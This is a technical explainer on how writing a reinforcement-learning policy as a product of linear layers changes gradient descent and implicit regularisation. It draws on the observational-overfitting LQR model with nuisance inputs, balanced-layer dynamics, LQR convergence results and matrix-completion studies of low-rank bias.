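# Factorised policies and implicit regularisation: does writing a policy as a product of layers help it ignore nuisance inputs?

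## What is a factorised policy, and which inputs should it ignore?

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The simplest useful policy is a matrix. If the observation is a list of numbers o, the action is a = Ko, and the entries of K are the weights that training adjusts. A factorised policy writes the same matrix as a product, for instance K = K2K1, where K1 acts first on the observation and K2 acts on the result. Training then adjusts the factors instead of adjusting K directly. Multiplying the factors gives back a single matrix, the end-to-end policy, so factorising adds no policies that a single matrix couldn't express. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and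 colleagues, 2019) nevertheless reported that factorising helped policies cope with situations absent from their training, in a problem built around inputs that a policy ought to ignore.

Their motivating case was the Sonic benchmark. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced this benchmark, which takes 58 levels from three Sonic the Hedgehog video games and reserves 11 of them for testing. Reward grows with horizontal distance, scaled so that reaching the end of any level earns 9,000 points, plus up to 1,000 for speed. Song and colleagues trained image-reading networks on the other 47 levels until they earned 5,000 points, then measured their reward on the 11 unseen ones. Saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds. These are no use for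 deciding when to jump, but they do change as Sonic progresses. The game replays almost identically on each attempt, so a given time on the clock corresponds to a place in the level, and the scenery slides backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

Heat maps alone would be weak evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps and found further experimental support for only three. They recommend using such maps as a source of hypotheses. Song and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached 5,000 points on the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a small convolutional network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper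 one. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

The gains are also small compared with the drop from 5,000 points to little more than 1,000. The scoreboard can explain only a small part of that drop, and the unseen levels differ in layout as well as appearance. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that agents struggled to generalise from so few Sonic levels and that progress on the benchmark was hard to measure. Although Sonic provides good evidence that agents come to depend on irrelevant inputs, it is a poor benchmark for testing ways to prevent this.

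The same thing happens outside games. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a language-model agent on 500 factual questions, which require web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which require running code. In one version they put a meaningless tag, styled like a web-index label, in front of every factual question. On a separate set of mathematics problems, the trained agent searched the web 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy barely changed (83.0% against 84.4%), so checking only the final answers would not have revealed the extra searches.

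### The observation model

To isolate the problem, Song and colleagues built a version in which only the irrelevant inputs change. An environment is one version of the task, such as a level in Sonic. A signal input is a part of the observation whose relation to the underlying state is the same in every environment, while a distractor, or nuisance input, is a part whose relation to the state changes between environments. The agent trains on m environments drawn at random from a larger population, and the generalisation gap is its average performance in those m minus its average performance over the whole population. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) warn that the gap means little by itself, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly everywhere and has a gap of zero.

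The underlying task is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control theory. The state s is a list of n numbers. At each step the next state is As + Ba, for fixed matrices A and B, and the agent incurs a cost that is quadratic in the state and the action, sᵀQs + aᵀRa. The best policy for an agent that sees the state is itself a matrix, a = Ps. LQR is useful here because it is far simpler than Sonic. The cost is an exact, deterministic function of the weights, so training can use plain gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. Exploration and sampling noise therefore don't affect comparisons. The cost is not convex, but Song and colleagues point out that all its minima are global, so a policy trained to a minimum has the lowest possible training cost.

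The agent does not see s. In environment i it sees

o = [Wc; Wi]s,

where the semicolon stacks one block on top of the other. The signal map Wc is an n × n matrix that stays fixed across environments. The distractor map Wi is a p × n matrix that Song and colleagues draw afresh for each environment, with p usually much larger than n; their default is 100 signal inputs and 1,000 distractor inputs. Both maps have orthonormal columns, which means WcᵀWc = I and WiᵀWi = I. The second of these equations gives the problem its bite. Multiplying the distractor block by Wiᵀ recovers the state perfectly, so within any one environment the distractor is as informative as the signal. It is closer to the timer in Sonic than to random static on the screen.

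At test time the agent sees new distractor maps, but the dynamics and the reward stay the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore classify the task as one where only the observation function varies, and they note that its training and test environments come from the same distribution. Other shifts change the starting states, the dynamics or the reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls generalising to new dynamics "dynamics generalisation" and generalising to new rewards "task generalisation".

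### The ideal policy and its rivals

The policy K = [Kc Kd] has columns Kc that act on the signal and columns Kd that act on the distractor, so its action in environment i is (KcWc + KdWi)s. To be right in every environment, it must satisfy KcWc + KdWi = P for every possible Wi. KcWc is the same in every environment, so KdWi must be too. Since −Wi is as likely to be drawn as Wi, KdWi must equal −KdWi, which means it is zero for every Wi. Therefore Kd = 0 and Kc = PWcᵀ.

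A one-step version of the problem, which Song and colleagues analyse in their appendix, puts a price on the distractor weights. The state starts as n independent standard normal numbers, the agent acts once, the next state is s + a, and the cost is half its squared length. The best action is therefore −s, or P = −I. Averaged over all distractor maps, the expected cost of a policy comes to

½‖I + KcWc‖² + (n/2p)‖Kd‖²,

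where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The cross terms vanish because Wi averages to zero. Weight on the distractor appears only in the second term, where it can only add to the cost. The minimum is zero, and only the policy with Kc = −Wcᵀ and Kd = 0 attains it.

An agent in training never sees that average, only its own m environments. Take m = 1, and consider the policies

K = [αPWcᵀ (1 − α)PWiᵀ]

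for any number α. In the training environment the signal block contributes αPs and the distractor block contributes (1 − α)Ps, which add up to Ps whatever α is. With α = 1 the policy reads the signal alone; with α = 0 it reads the distractor alone. The actions are identical, and so are the costs, so no quantity of data from that environment can tell these policies apart. They come apart in a new environment j, where the action becomes αPs + (1 − α)PWiᵀWj s. The useful part has shrunk to a fraction α of what it should be. The remainder is the policy's response to a scrambled copy of the state, whose length is typically √(n/p) times that of the state itself, or about a third at the default sizes.

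This family is a small part of the set of policies that fit. At the default sizes, K has 110,000 entries, and each environment imposes 10,000 equations on them. With randomly drawn maps, the ideal policy becomes the only exact fit once the number of environments, m, reaches 1 + p/n, which is 11 at those sizes. Later papers have modified the problem. For example, *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) multiplies the signal by 0.1, so the ideal policy needs signal weights ten times as large.

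### A version with one number

The same difficulty arises in a scalar case. The state is a single number s with mean 0 and variance 1, the right action is −s, and the cost is ½(s + a)². One signal input equals s in every environment. Each environment also has its own distractor input, which equals s in that environment and 0 in all the others. In the general notation, n = 1, Wc = 1, and Wi is a column with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This is a small instance of the case in Song and colleagues' main theorem, where the distractor maps of the training environments are orthogonal to one another.

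Write c for the weight on the signal and dᵢ for the weight on distractor i. Fitting training environment i exactly means c + dᵢ = −1. With two training environments the observations are (s, s, 0, 0) and (s, 0, s, 0), and a third, unseen environment produces (s, 0, 0, s). Here are three policies that fit the training environments perfectly:

| Weights (c, d₁, d₂, d₃) | Action in environments 1 and 2 | Action in environment 3 | Expected cost in environment 3 |
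|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0, 0, 0) | −s | −s | 0 |
| (−½, −½, −½, 0) | −s | −½s | 1/8 |
| (0, −1, −1, 0) | −s | 0 | 1/2 |

The training data don't constrain d₃, because its input is always 0 during training, and the table sets d₃ to 0. In this example, unlike in the general model, the policy (0, −1, −1, −1) would also act correctly in all three environments, without using the signal. But training could reach that policy only if d₃ happened to start at the right value. When d₃ is 0, the action in environment 3 is cs, which is correct only if c = −1, and that forces d₁ and d₂ to be 0.

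### What factorising leaves unchanged

All of this holds whether K is one matrix or a product. Suppose K1 turns the n + p inputs into h intermediate numbers, the hidden layer, and K2 turns those into the action, which has n components in the one-step problem. Any K1 and K2 multiply to give a single matrix K, so the product form adds no new policies. Conversely, if h is at least n, every K can be factorised: K1 computes Ko in its first n outputs and zeros in the rest, and K2 passes the first n through. A hidden layer narrower than n would restrict the policy because it caps the rank of K. In the scalar example, a hidden layer of width one is enough. A factorised policy is therefore overparameterised, meaning it has more trainable weights than the function needs, and many pairs of factors give the same K. For instance, doubling K1 and halving K2 doesn't change how the agent acts.

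Stacking layers in an ordinary neural network enlarges what the network can express because a nonlinear function sits between them. Song and colleagues left that function out on purpose, so the layered policy and the single matrix can express the same set of policies. When both are trained on the same m environments, any difference between the learned policies must come from where the weights start and how gradient descent moves them. Other work on LQR gives reason to expect some difference. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) studies controllers of exactly this form, with any number of layers, and reports that gradient training converges faster, in a certain sense, than with a single matrix. For a controller with one nonlinear hidden layer, *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR* (2026) observes that rewriting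 the policy changes its effective update even though the algorithm is still gradient descent. Faster or altered training does not guarantee a better policy in new environments.

Implicit regularisation, or implicit bias, is a training procedure's preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well, when the objective contains no penalty that would favour them. In the textbook case, a linear model has more inputs than training examples. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. A policy trained as a single matrix therefore already has such a preference, and the factorised policy has to improve on it. An explicit penalty would be a less interesting remedy here. Song and colleagues concede that penalising the first layer's weights on the distractor solves their problem trivially,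 because the distractor always occupies the same positions in the observation. That solution doesn't carry over to Sonic, where the clouds move.

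## How does factorising a policy change gradient descent?

Let J(K) be the training cost of a policy K, and let G be its gradient, a matrix of the same shape as K that holds the slope of the cost with respect to each weight. Gradient descent on a single matrix replaces K with K − ηG at every step, where η is a small step size. As the steps shrink, the updates approach a smooth path, the gradient flow, along which

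dK/dt = −G.

Most of the theory concerns gradient flow because it is easier to solve, and gradient descent with small steps stays close to it.

For the factorised policy K = K2K1, training follows the slope of the cost in each layer separately. By the chain rule, the gradient is K2ᵀG with respect to K1 and GK1ᵀ with respect to K2, so

dK1/dt = −K2ᵀG and dK2/dt = −GK1ᵀ.

Each layer's speed depends on the other layer. The product rule then gives the motion of the end-to-end policy:

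dK/dt = (dK2/dt)K1 + K2(dK1/dt) = −(K2K2ᵀG + GK1ᵀK1).

Both forms start from the same gradient G, but the factorised form updates the policy using K2K2ᵀG + GK1ᵀK1 instead of G alone. K2K2ᵀ rescales the update across action directions, and K1ᵀK1 rescales it across observation directions. If K1 passes on one observation direction strongly and another weakly, the second term changes the policy's response to the first direction much faster, other things being equal. Optimisation researchers call such multipliers preconditioners. They usually design them to speed up training, but here the multipliers come from the policy's own weights.

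The preconditioner also depends on how K is split between the two layers. Doubling K1 and halving K2 leaves K unchanged, but it multiplies K1ᵀK1 by four and divides K2K2ᵀ by four, so the next update is different.

### Balanced layers

One quantity never changes along the gradient flow. From the two layer equations,

d(K2ᵀK2)/dt = −(K2ᵀGK1ᵀ + K1GᵀK2) = d(K1K1ᵀ)/dt,

so the difference K2ᵀK2 − K1K1ᵀ, the imbalance, keeps its initial value throughout training. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, prove the same for every pair of adjacent layers in a product of any length, whatever the cost function. Layers with zero imbalance are balanced, and they stay so.

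Exact balance at the start is an idealisation, but small initial weights come close to it. If the weights start at around 0.01, each observation input and each action component contributes only around 0.0001 to an entry of the imbalance. The imbalance stays fixed while the layers grow, so a small initial imbalance soon becomes negligible by comparison.

Balance makes it possible to write the motion of K without mentioning the layers. Substituting K1K1ᵀ = K2ᵀK2 gives

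KKᵀ = K2K1K1ᵀK2ᵀ = K2K2ᵀK2K2ᵀ = (K2K2ᵀ)²,

so K2K2ᵀ is the matrix square root of KKᵀ. In the same way, K1ᵀK1 is the square root of KᵀK. The end-to-end policy therefore follows

dK/dt = −((KKᵀ)^½ G + G(KᵀK)^½).

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, proved the general version. For N balanced layers,

dK/dt = −Σⱼ (KKᵀ)^((j−1)/N) G (KᵀK)^((N−j)/N), with j running from 1 to N.

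Setting N = 1 recovers −G, and N = 2 gives the equation above. The formula does not depend on the width of the hidden layers, so as long as they are wide enough not to restrict K, only the number of layers matters.

The formula's effect is visible in the singular value decomposition, which writes K as a sum of components σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ. Each component maps an observation direction vᵣ to an action direction uᵣ with strength σᵣ, the singular value. Cohen and Razin's general expression implies that, with two layers, the update along uᵣv_qᵀ is multiplied by σᵣ + σ_q. The link between an action direction and an observation direction therefore changes quickly if the policy already uses both strongly. If the policy uses only one of them, the multiplier is that direction's singular value, and if it uses neither, the multiplier is zero and the link doesn't change.

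Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived the equation for each singular value:

dσᵣ/dt = −N σᵣ^(2−2/N) uᵣᵀGvᵣ.

The multiplier is 1 for a single matrix, 2σᵣ for two layers and 3σᵣ^(4/3) for three. Suppose two components both start at 0.01, and the gradient pushes the first upwards with constant force 1 and the second with force ½. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached 0.505 with a single matrix, 0.1 with two layers and 0.045 with three. With two or three layers, the multiplier grows with the component, so components that get ahead pull further ahead. This produces the preference for low-rank and sparse solutions that theorists attribute to factorised models.

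### A plateau, then fast learning

In the scalar case K is a single number k, the product of two weights u and v. Reverse the sign of the action so that the correct value is k = 1, and let the cost be ½(k − 1)². A single weight then follows dk/dt = 1 − k. The product follows

dk/dt = (u² + v²)(1 − k),

where u² + v² acts as a speed factor. If the layers are balanced, u² = v² and the speed factor is 2|k|. At k = 0.01 it is 0.02, so the product learns at a fiftieth of the speed of a single weight. At k = 1 it is 2, so the product learns twice as fast. Starting from k = 0.01, these equations give the following times:

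| Value of k reached | One weight | Two balanced layers | Three balanced layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.30 | 3.77 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 3.40 | 4.59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.60 | 5.40 |
| 0.999 | 6.90 | 5.75 | 6.17 |

The single weight learns fastest at first and slows down as it approaches the target. The two-layer product barely changes at first, then rises quickly and catches up with the single weight at 0.99. How long the slow start lasts depends on the starting point. From k = 0.0001, the single weight still takes only 0.69 units of time to reach 0.5, while two layers take 4.6 and three layers take about 20.7. Arora, Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained products of matrices to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 matrix. The singular values rose slowly from near zero and then rapidly, and the change in speed was sharper with more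 layers.

The plateau exists because the origin is a stationary point of the factorised cost. When K1 and K2 are both zero, the gradients K2ᵀG and GK1ᵀ vanish even if G is large, so training that starts there never moves. A single matrix can start from zero without this problem. With two layers the origin is a strict saddle, meaning a stationary point with at least one direction in which the cost curves downwards, and a small push is usually enough to leave it. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out that with more than two layers the origin is a non-strict saddle. The cost is flat to second order there, which makes it harder to rule out that gradient flow converges to the origin.

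The scalar case also has starting points from which training fails. Suppose u = 0.1 and v = −0.1, so that k = −0.01 while the target is 1. These layers are balanced, so the speed factor is 2|k|, which falls to zero as k rises towards zero. The product therefore approaches 0 but never crosses it, whereas a single weight would pass through. This happens only when v = −u exactly, so random initialisation avoids it with probability one, but starts close to that line spend a long time near the saddle.

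### When factorising speeds up training

If depth makes the start so slow, it may seem odd that Arora, Cohen and Hazan are known for the claim that it can accelerate training. Their simplest example replaces the weight vector w of a linear regression by a vector times one extra number, w = cw₁. Leaving out terms of order η², a gradient step on c and w₁ changes the product to

w − ηc²∇ − (ηg/c)w,

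where ∇ is the cost's gradient with respect to w and g is its slope with respect to c. The first change is an ordinary gradient step with a learning rate that varies during training. The second rescales the weights already there. If training began near zero, those weights are an accumulation of past gradients, so the rescaling repeats past movement, much as the standard acceleration method called momentum does.

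For regression with the error raised to the power p, they find that this speeds up training only when p is greater than 2. That explains why earlier work by Saxe and colleagues on squared error, where p = 2, found that depth slows training modestly. In some of their experiments with p above 2, the factorised model trained faster than plain gradient descent and also faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two widely used methods that adapt the step size for each weight. They also prove that no penalty added to the loss can reproduce the acceleration, provided the gradient of the loss isn't zero when all the weights are zero. So ordinary regularisation of a single matrix can at best approximate the effect of factorising, even though that effect is usually called "implicit regularisation".

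Unbalanced layers are another way to avoid the plateau. In the scalar case, write d = u² − v² for the imbalance (the sign is immaterial here). Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, derive an exact rate for squared error, which amounts to the speed factor

u² + v² = √(d² + 4k²).

Since d never changes, the speed factor can't fall below |d|. With d = 1, it is 1.0002 at k = 0.01, fifty times its value for balanced layers, and the product reaches 0.5 in about 0.59 units of time, slightly sooner than the single weight does. A second condition, which Min and colleagues call sufficient margin, also guarantees exponential convergence. It requires the initial product to be closer to the target than zero is. They extend both conditions to matrices, where the bounds are more complicated because different directions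 can have different imbalances.

### Convergence in linear quadratic control

Unlike a squared error in K, the LQR cost is finite only for stabilising policies, under which the state decays to zero, so training has to stay among them. Eduardo Sontag's *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* summarises work with Arthur de Oliveira, Milad Siami and others. It covers factorised controllers that measure the state directly and act in continuous time, so the state obeys ds/dt = As + Ba.

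For any number of layers, gradient flow that starts at a stabilising policy stays among the stabilising policies and converges to a stationary point. For two layers, Sontag also reports that every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, and that training reaches the optimal policy from all starting points except a set of measure zero. At the saddles, the end-to-end policy contains only some of the optimal policy's singular components. Trajectories that pass near a saddle slow down there.

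In his one-dimensional example, factorising speeds up gradient descent when the policy starts too large. The state obeys ds/dt = a and starts at 1, the policy is a = −ks with k > 0, and the cost is the integral of s² + a² over time. The cost equals (1 + k²)/2k, which has its minimum of 1 at k = 1. When k is large, the slope of the cost is close to ½, so gradient descent on a single weight reduces k at a nearly constant rate. Starting from k = 100, it takes about 201 units of time to reach 1.1. Two balanced layers multiply the slope by 2k, which gives dk/dt = −(k − 1/k), and the same decrease takes 5.4 units. The preconditioner helps here because it makes k change faster when k is large.

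That advantage doesn't carry over directly to the distractor problem, which runs in discrete time. Sontag notes that for discrete-time LQR, a single matrix already converges exponentially from every stabilising start. In continuous time a single matrix doesn't, but factorising it gives a uniform exponential rate wherever the imbalance stays above some positive level. He proves this for one state variable, one action variable and two layers of any width.

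He also states a speed-up theorem for the same scalar setting: if two starting points have equal cost, training from the one with the larger imbalance has the lower cost at every later moment. For larger systems, the evidence is numerical. In a simulation with five state variables, three action variables and ten hidden units, training converged faster with more imbalance, and even balanced layers did better than a single matrix. The factorised controller also slowed down near a saddle in this simulation, which the single matrix never did.

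### Errors in the gradient

An agent that learns from experience must estimate its gradient, and the estimates contain errors. Control theorists call tolerance of such errors input-to-state stability. If training has this property, it ends up near the optimum from every starting point, at a distance that depends only on the size of the errors and shrinks to zero as they do.

de Oliveira, Siami and Sontag (2023), in *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow*, tested two-layer training against this standard. They studied linear regression rather than LQR and added an arbitrary disturbance to each layer's gradient. The loss then falls at a rate of at least

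(loss) × (σ²min(K1) + σ²min(K2)) − ½(size of the disturbance)²,

where σmin is a layer's smallest singular value. When both layers are small, the first term is small too, and even modest errors can overwhelm it. In the scalar example with u = v = 0.1, the slope in each layer is only 0.099, so an error of 0.1 in the wrong direction is enough to stop progress. For a single weight at the same value of k, the slope is 0.99 and the error would have to be ten times as large.

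De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that factorising destroys global input-to-state stability. Even without errors, training converges to the saddle at the origin when it starts with v = −u, so it can't get near the optimum from every starting point. For one input and one output, they recover a weaker guarantee that holds for starting points in regions away from the line v = −u, as long as the disturbance stays below a bound that depends on the region.

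Sontag describes a similar guarantee for scalar LQR. If the layers start far enough from the line K1 = −K2ᵀ, sufficiently small errors leave the final cost arbitrarily close to the optimum. The required distance depends on the system. If the system is stable without control, any starting point off the line is enough, but an unstable system requires a definite minimum distance. The practical disadvantage of factorising is therefore greatest for small, balanced layers, which also have the longest plateau.

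### A controller with a nonlinear layer

Finite steps and nonlinear layers complicate this picture, and *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, by Jhojan Rodriguez-Gil and César Uribe, works out a case with both. The system has one state variable and runs in discrete time. The policy adds a small neural network to a linear controller that already stabilises the system:

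a = K0s + Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼs).

A ReLU, the function max(0, x), makes each hidden unit respond to only one sign of the state. The whole policy is therefore equivalent to two gains, one for positive states and one for negative states.

A gradient step on the weights changes each gain by −η times its slope g times a speed factor, plus two corrections. The speed factor is the sum of wⱼ² + vⱼ² over the units that respond to that gain's input sign, the same expression as u² + v² above. The first correction is of order η² and arises because steps are finite. The second accounts for units whose input weight wⱼ changes sign during the step, which moves them from one gain to the other. Finite steps also slightly change the conserved quantity, the imbalance wⱼ² − vⱼ². While a unit keeps its sign, each step multiplies its imbalance by 1 − η²g², so a balanced unit stays balanced and any imbalance slowly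 shrinks.

Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe prove that, with high probability, every policy gradient descent produces is stabilising and the excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The allowed step size and the guaranteed rate don't depend on the number of hidden units. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a sufficiently wide layer and a particular initialisation. For a large number β, the squared input weights must initially sum to about β and the squared output weights to about 1/β².

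That is a very unbalanced start, and it makes the problem easier. As long as no unit changes sign, the proof shows that each speed factor can grow to at most about 3.1 times its initial value, and this limit falls towards 1 as β increases. So the theorem shows that a neural controller can train safely and quickly when the preconditioner changes little. It doesn't cover training from small, balanced weights, where the speed factor starts near zero and grows.

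### Speed and destination

These control results concern whether training reaches the optimum and how fast. In each, the controller sees the state, so there is only one optimal policy. Arora, Hu and colleagues instead study what kind of solution training finds, leaving aside whether and how quickly it finds an optimal one. In the distractor problem, many policies fit the training environments, so it matters which one training reaches.

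The two forms can end at different policies because gradient descent affects their responses to unseen inputs differently. Suppose an observation direction x never occurs in training. The gradient G then has no component along x, so Gx = 0. With a single matrix K, gradient descent never changes the response Kx. In the factorised form, it never changes K1x either, but it does change K2, so the response K2K1x changes.

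For example, a factorised policy might have two inputs and one hidden unit, with all three weights starting at 0.1 and the second input fixed at zero throughout training. Both end-to-end weights start at 0.01, and the first has to reach 1. A single matrix with the same starting end-to-end weights finishes at (1, 0.01). In the factorised policy, the output weight and the first input weight both grow to 1 while the second input weight stays at 0.1, so the end-to-end weights finish at (1, 0.1). The policy's response to the second input has grown tenfold, even though that input was always zero in training. If the second input weight had started at zero, the response to that input would have stayed at zero in both policies.

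Min and colleagues give conditions under which this side effect disappears and the factorised model reaches the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. A single matrix reaches that solution if its initial response to unseen directions is zero. The factorised form also needs K1 to send seen and unseen directions to perpendicular vectors in the hidden layer. Balanced layers that meet the first condition also meet the second, because balance makes K1ᵀK1 the square root of KᵀK, so Kx = 0 implies K1x = 0.

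Wide layers with random weights approximately satisfy both conditions. If each weight has variance 1/h, where h is the width, Min and colleagues' bound on the distance to the minimum-norm solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√h. A sufficiently wide factorised model with this common initialisation therefore ends up almost where a single matrix starting from zero would, so any advantage it has in new environments must have another cause.

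The scalar speed factor √(d² + 4k²) may explain why imbalance has this effect. For balanced layers (d = 0), it is 100 times larger at k = 1 than at k = 0.01, which lets the product learn strong components before weak ones. The ratio drops to 2.2 with d = 1 and 1.02 with d = 10. With d = 10, the product trains almost exactly like a single weight with a step size ten times larger, so it has no plateau and no longer learns strong components first.

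## Which solutions do factorised linear models prefer?

A linear model can be simple because its weights are small, because its matrix has low rank, or because it ignores most of its inputs. The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, measures the size of the weights. Rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, is often used in place of rank because it is convex and so easier to minimise. Similarly, the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, is used in place of the number of non-zero weights. A model can be simpler than another by one of these measures and more complex by a different one. Which kind of simplicity training favours depends on how the layers are built, how large their initial weights are and what the data leave undetermined.

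### Missing entries and low rank

The low-rank preference is easiest to see in matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a matrix from some of its entries. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has a 1 in three positions and its bottom-right entry is missing. A single matrix trained from zero leaves the missing entry at 0, because the loss doesn't depend on it. That completion has the smallest ℓ2 norm, but its rank is 2. Training K = K2K1 from very small weights sets the missing entry to 1 instead, which gives rank 1. The entries of a product share weights, so fitting the three known entries also changes the fourth.

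In this example, the rank-1 completion also has the smallest nuclear norm (2, against 2.24 with a 0 in the corner). In 2017, Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that this holds in general: with small steps and a start close enough to zero, gradient descent on a two-layer product converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved a special case of matrix sensing, a broader problem in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. As Arora and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes that

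- the solution is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues;
- the matrices of measurement weights are symmetric and commute, so that AB = BA for any two of them;
- training from ever smaller multiples of the identity approaches a limit, and that limit fits the data exactly.

The second assumption is restrictive. Even in the 2 × 2 example, the measurement matrices for the top-left entry and its neighbour do not commute.

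Arora and colleagues proved the same result for products of three or more layers. So if the nuclear norm were the whole explanation, extra layers would make no difference. To test this, they generated random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, revealed a random subset of the entries, and trained products of two, three and four layers to fit them. The hidden layers had width 100, so they did not restrict the rank. The step size and the standard deviation of the initial weights were both 0.001. For comparison, they computed the solution with the smallest nuclear norm.

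With many entries revealed, every method recovered the true matrix. With fewer, the products of three and four layers had much lower error on the missing entries than the two-layer product, and all of them beat the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. The products' solutions had a higher nuclear norm than that one but a lower effective rank, a measure that discounts very small singular values. Starting from weights half or a quarter as large strengthened the two-layer product's low-rank tendency, but smaller starting weights made no visible difference to the deeper products. The true matrices had low rank by construction, so a low-rank preference was bound to help. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the preference helps in general than that it exists and isn't described by the nuclear norm.

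The singular-value equation implies that adding layers widens the gap between components that get more force and those that get less. In the previous section's example, both components start at 0.01 and the second gets half as much force as the first. With two layers, the second component reaches 1 when the first reaches 100, but with three layers it can never exceed 0.08, however large the first becomes. Arora and colleagues suspect that no single norm captures this behaviour. They also rule out the obvious replacements for the nuclear norm, which raise the singular values to a power below 1 and add them up. In some problems that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the solution that training reaches isn't even a local minimum of these measures.

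*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) refuted the conjecture that gradient descent from small weights finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm. Its counterexample is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix whose known entries above the diagonal are a 1 in position (1, 3) and a 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3). The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2, a nuclear norm of 400 and no entry above 100. Training a two-layer product from infinitesimal weights instead reaches a rank-1 completion with a nuclear norm of 20,002, in which four of the filled-in entries are 10,000. A preference for low rank can therefore produce very large values where there are no data.

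Li and colleagues explain the behaviour as a greedy search over ranks. When K is near zero, the gradient G is almost constant, and each component of K grows exponentially at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue of −G. If the largest eigenvalue is twice the next and both components start at 10⁻⁶, the second has reached only 10⁻³ when the first reaches 1, or 10⁻⁶ if both start at 10⁻¹². So if K starts small enough, it is nearly rank 1 by the time it is large enough for G to change. It then settles near a rank-1 matrix that gradient descent can't improve without raising the rank. If that matrix fits the data, training ends there. Otherwise the matrix is a strict saddle, and training eventually leaves it along the top eigenvector of the new −G, which adds a second component. This process repeats until the fit is exact, and training stays longer at each saddle when the initial weights are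 smaller.

Their proof covers the first of these phases if the largest eigenvalue is positive and unique. For later phases, it also assumes that training arrives at each saddle with some weight already on the next direction. They simulated gradient descent on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries revealed, using 20 random starts at each of several initial sizes. Its path approached that of the greedy algorithm as the initial weights shrank. For three or more layers, they prove a similar result for an early stage of training that starts from a multiple of the identity. They also find that the greedy behaviour no longer requires such small initial weights. Arora and colleagues likewise saw that their deeper products were insensitive to initial size.

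### Regression with every output observed

Ordinary regression leaves different aspects of K undetermined, because each training observation o comes with a target for every component of Ko. The one-step distractor problem is of this kind, since the correct action −s has n components and the cost depends on all of them.

If the training observations span the whole input space, only one matrix K fits, and the factorised and single-matrix forms must end at the same place. Low rank can then appear only along the way. Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, illustrate this with a 200 × 200 target matrix of rank 3, whose non-zero eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1. They start both layers at 0.01 times the identity, so each component of the product starts at 0.0001. Solving the gradient flow for this case gives the time at which each component reaches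 half its target:

| Target value of component | One matrix | Two balanced layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4.61 |

A single matrix learns all three components at the same pace. The product learns them one at a time, and at time 2 it has the first two almost exactly right while the third is still at 0.005. Chou and colleagues propose stopping training at such a point if the goal is a low-rank approximation. If training continues, the product also learns the third component and loses its advantage in rank.

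The distractor problem usually has more inputs than the training environments can pin down. The training span is the set of observation directions that occur in at least one training environment, including all their combinations. Let Π be the matrix that projects an observation onto the training span. Any policy splits into two parts,

K = KΠ + K(I − Π).

The data determine the first part completely and place no constraint on the second, the untrained component. The minimum-norm solution sets the untrained component to zero. This also gives the lowest possible rank and the smallest nuclear norm, because multiplying K by a projection can't increase any of its singular values. All three measures therefore select the same policy in fully observed regression, unlike in matrix completion, where they favour different solutions and a stronger preference for low rank changes the answer. A factorised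 policy could have a strong preference for low rank and still reach the same solution as a single matrix trained from zero.

The two forms can still differ in how close they come to that policy. Min and colleagues give an exact expression for the difference. When a two-layer model trained on squared error has reached an exact fit, its end-to-end matrix is

(minimum-norm solution) + K2(end) K1(start) (I − Π).

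K1 appears here with its starting value because training never changes its response to directions outside the training span. If that starting value were a hundred times smaller, the leftover term would also be roughly a hundred times smaller, provided K2 ended training at about the same size. Small initial layers therefore lead to a solution close to the minimum-norm one.

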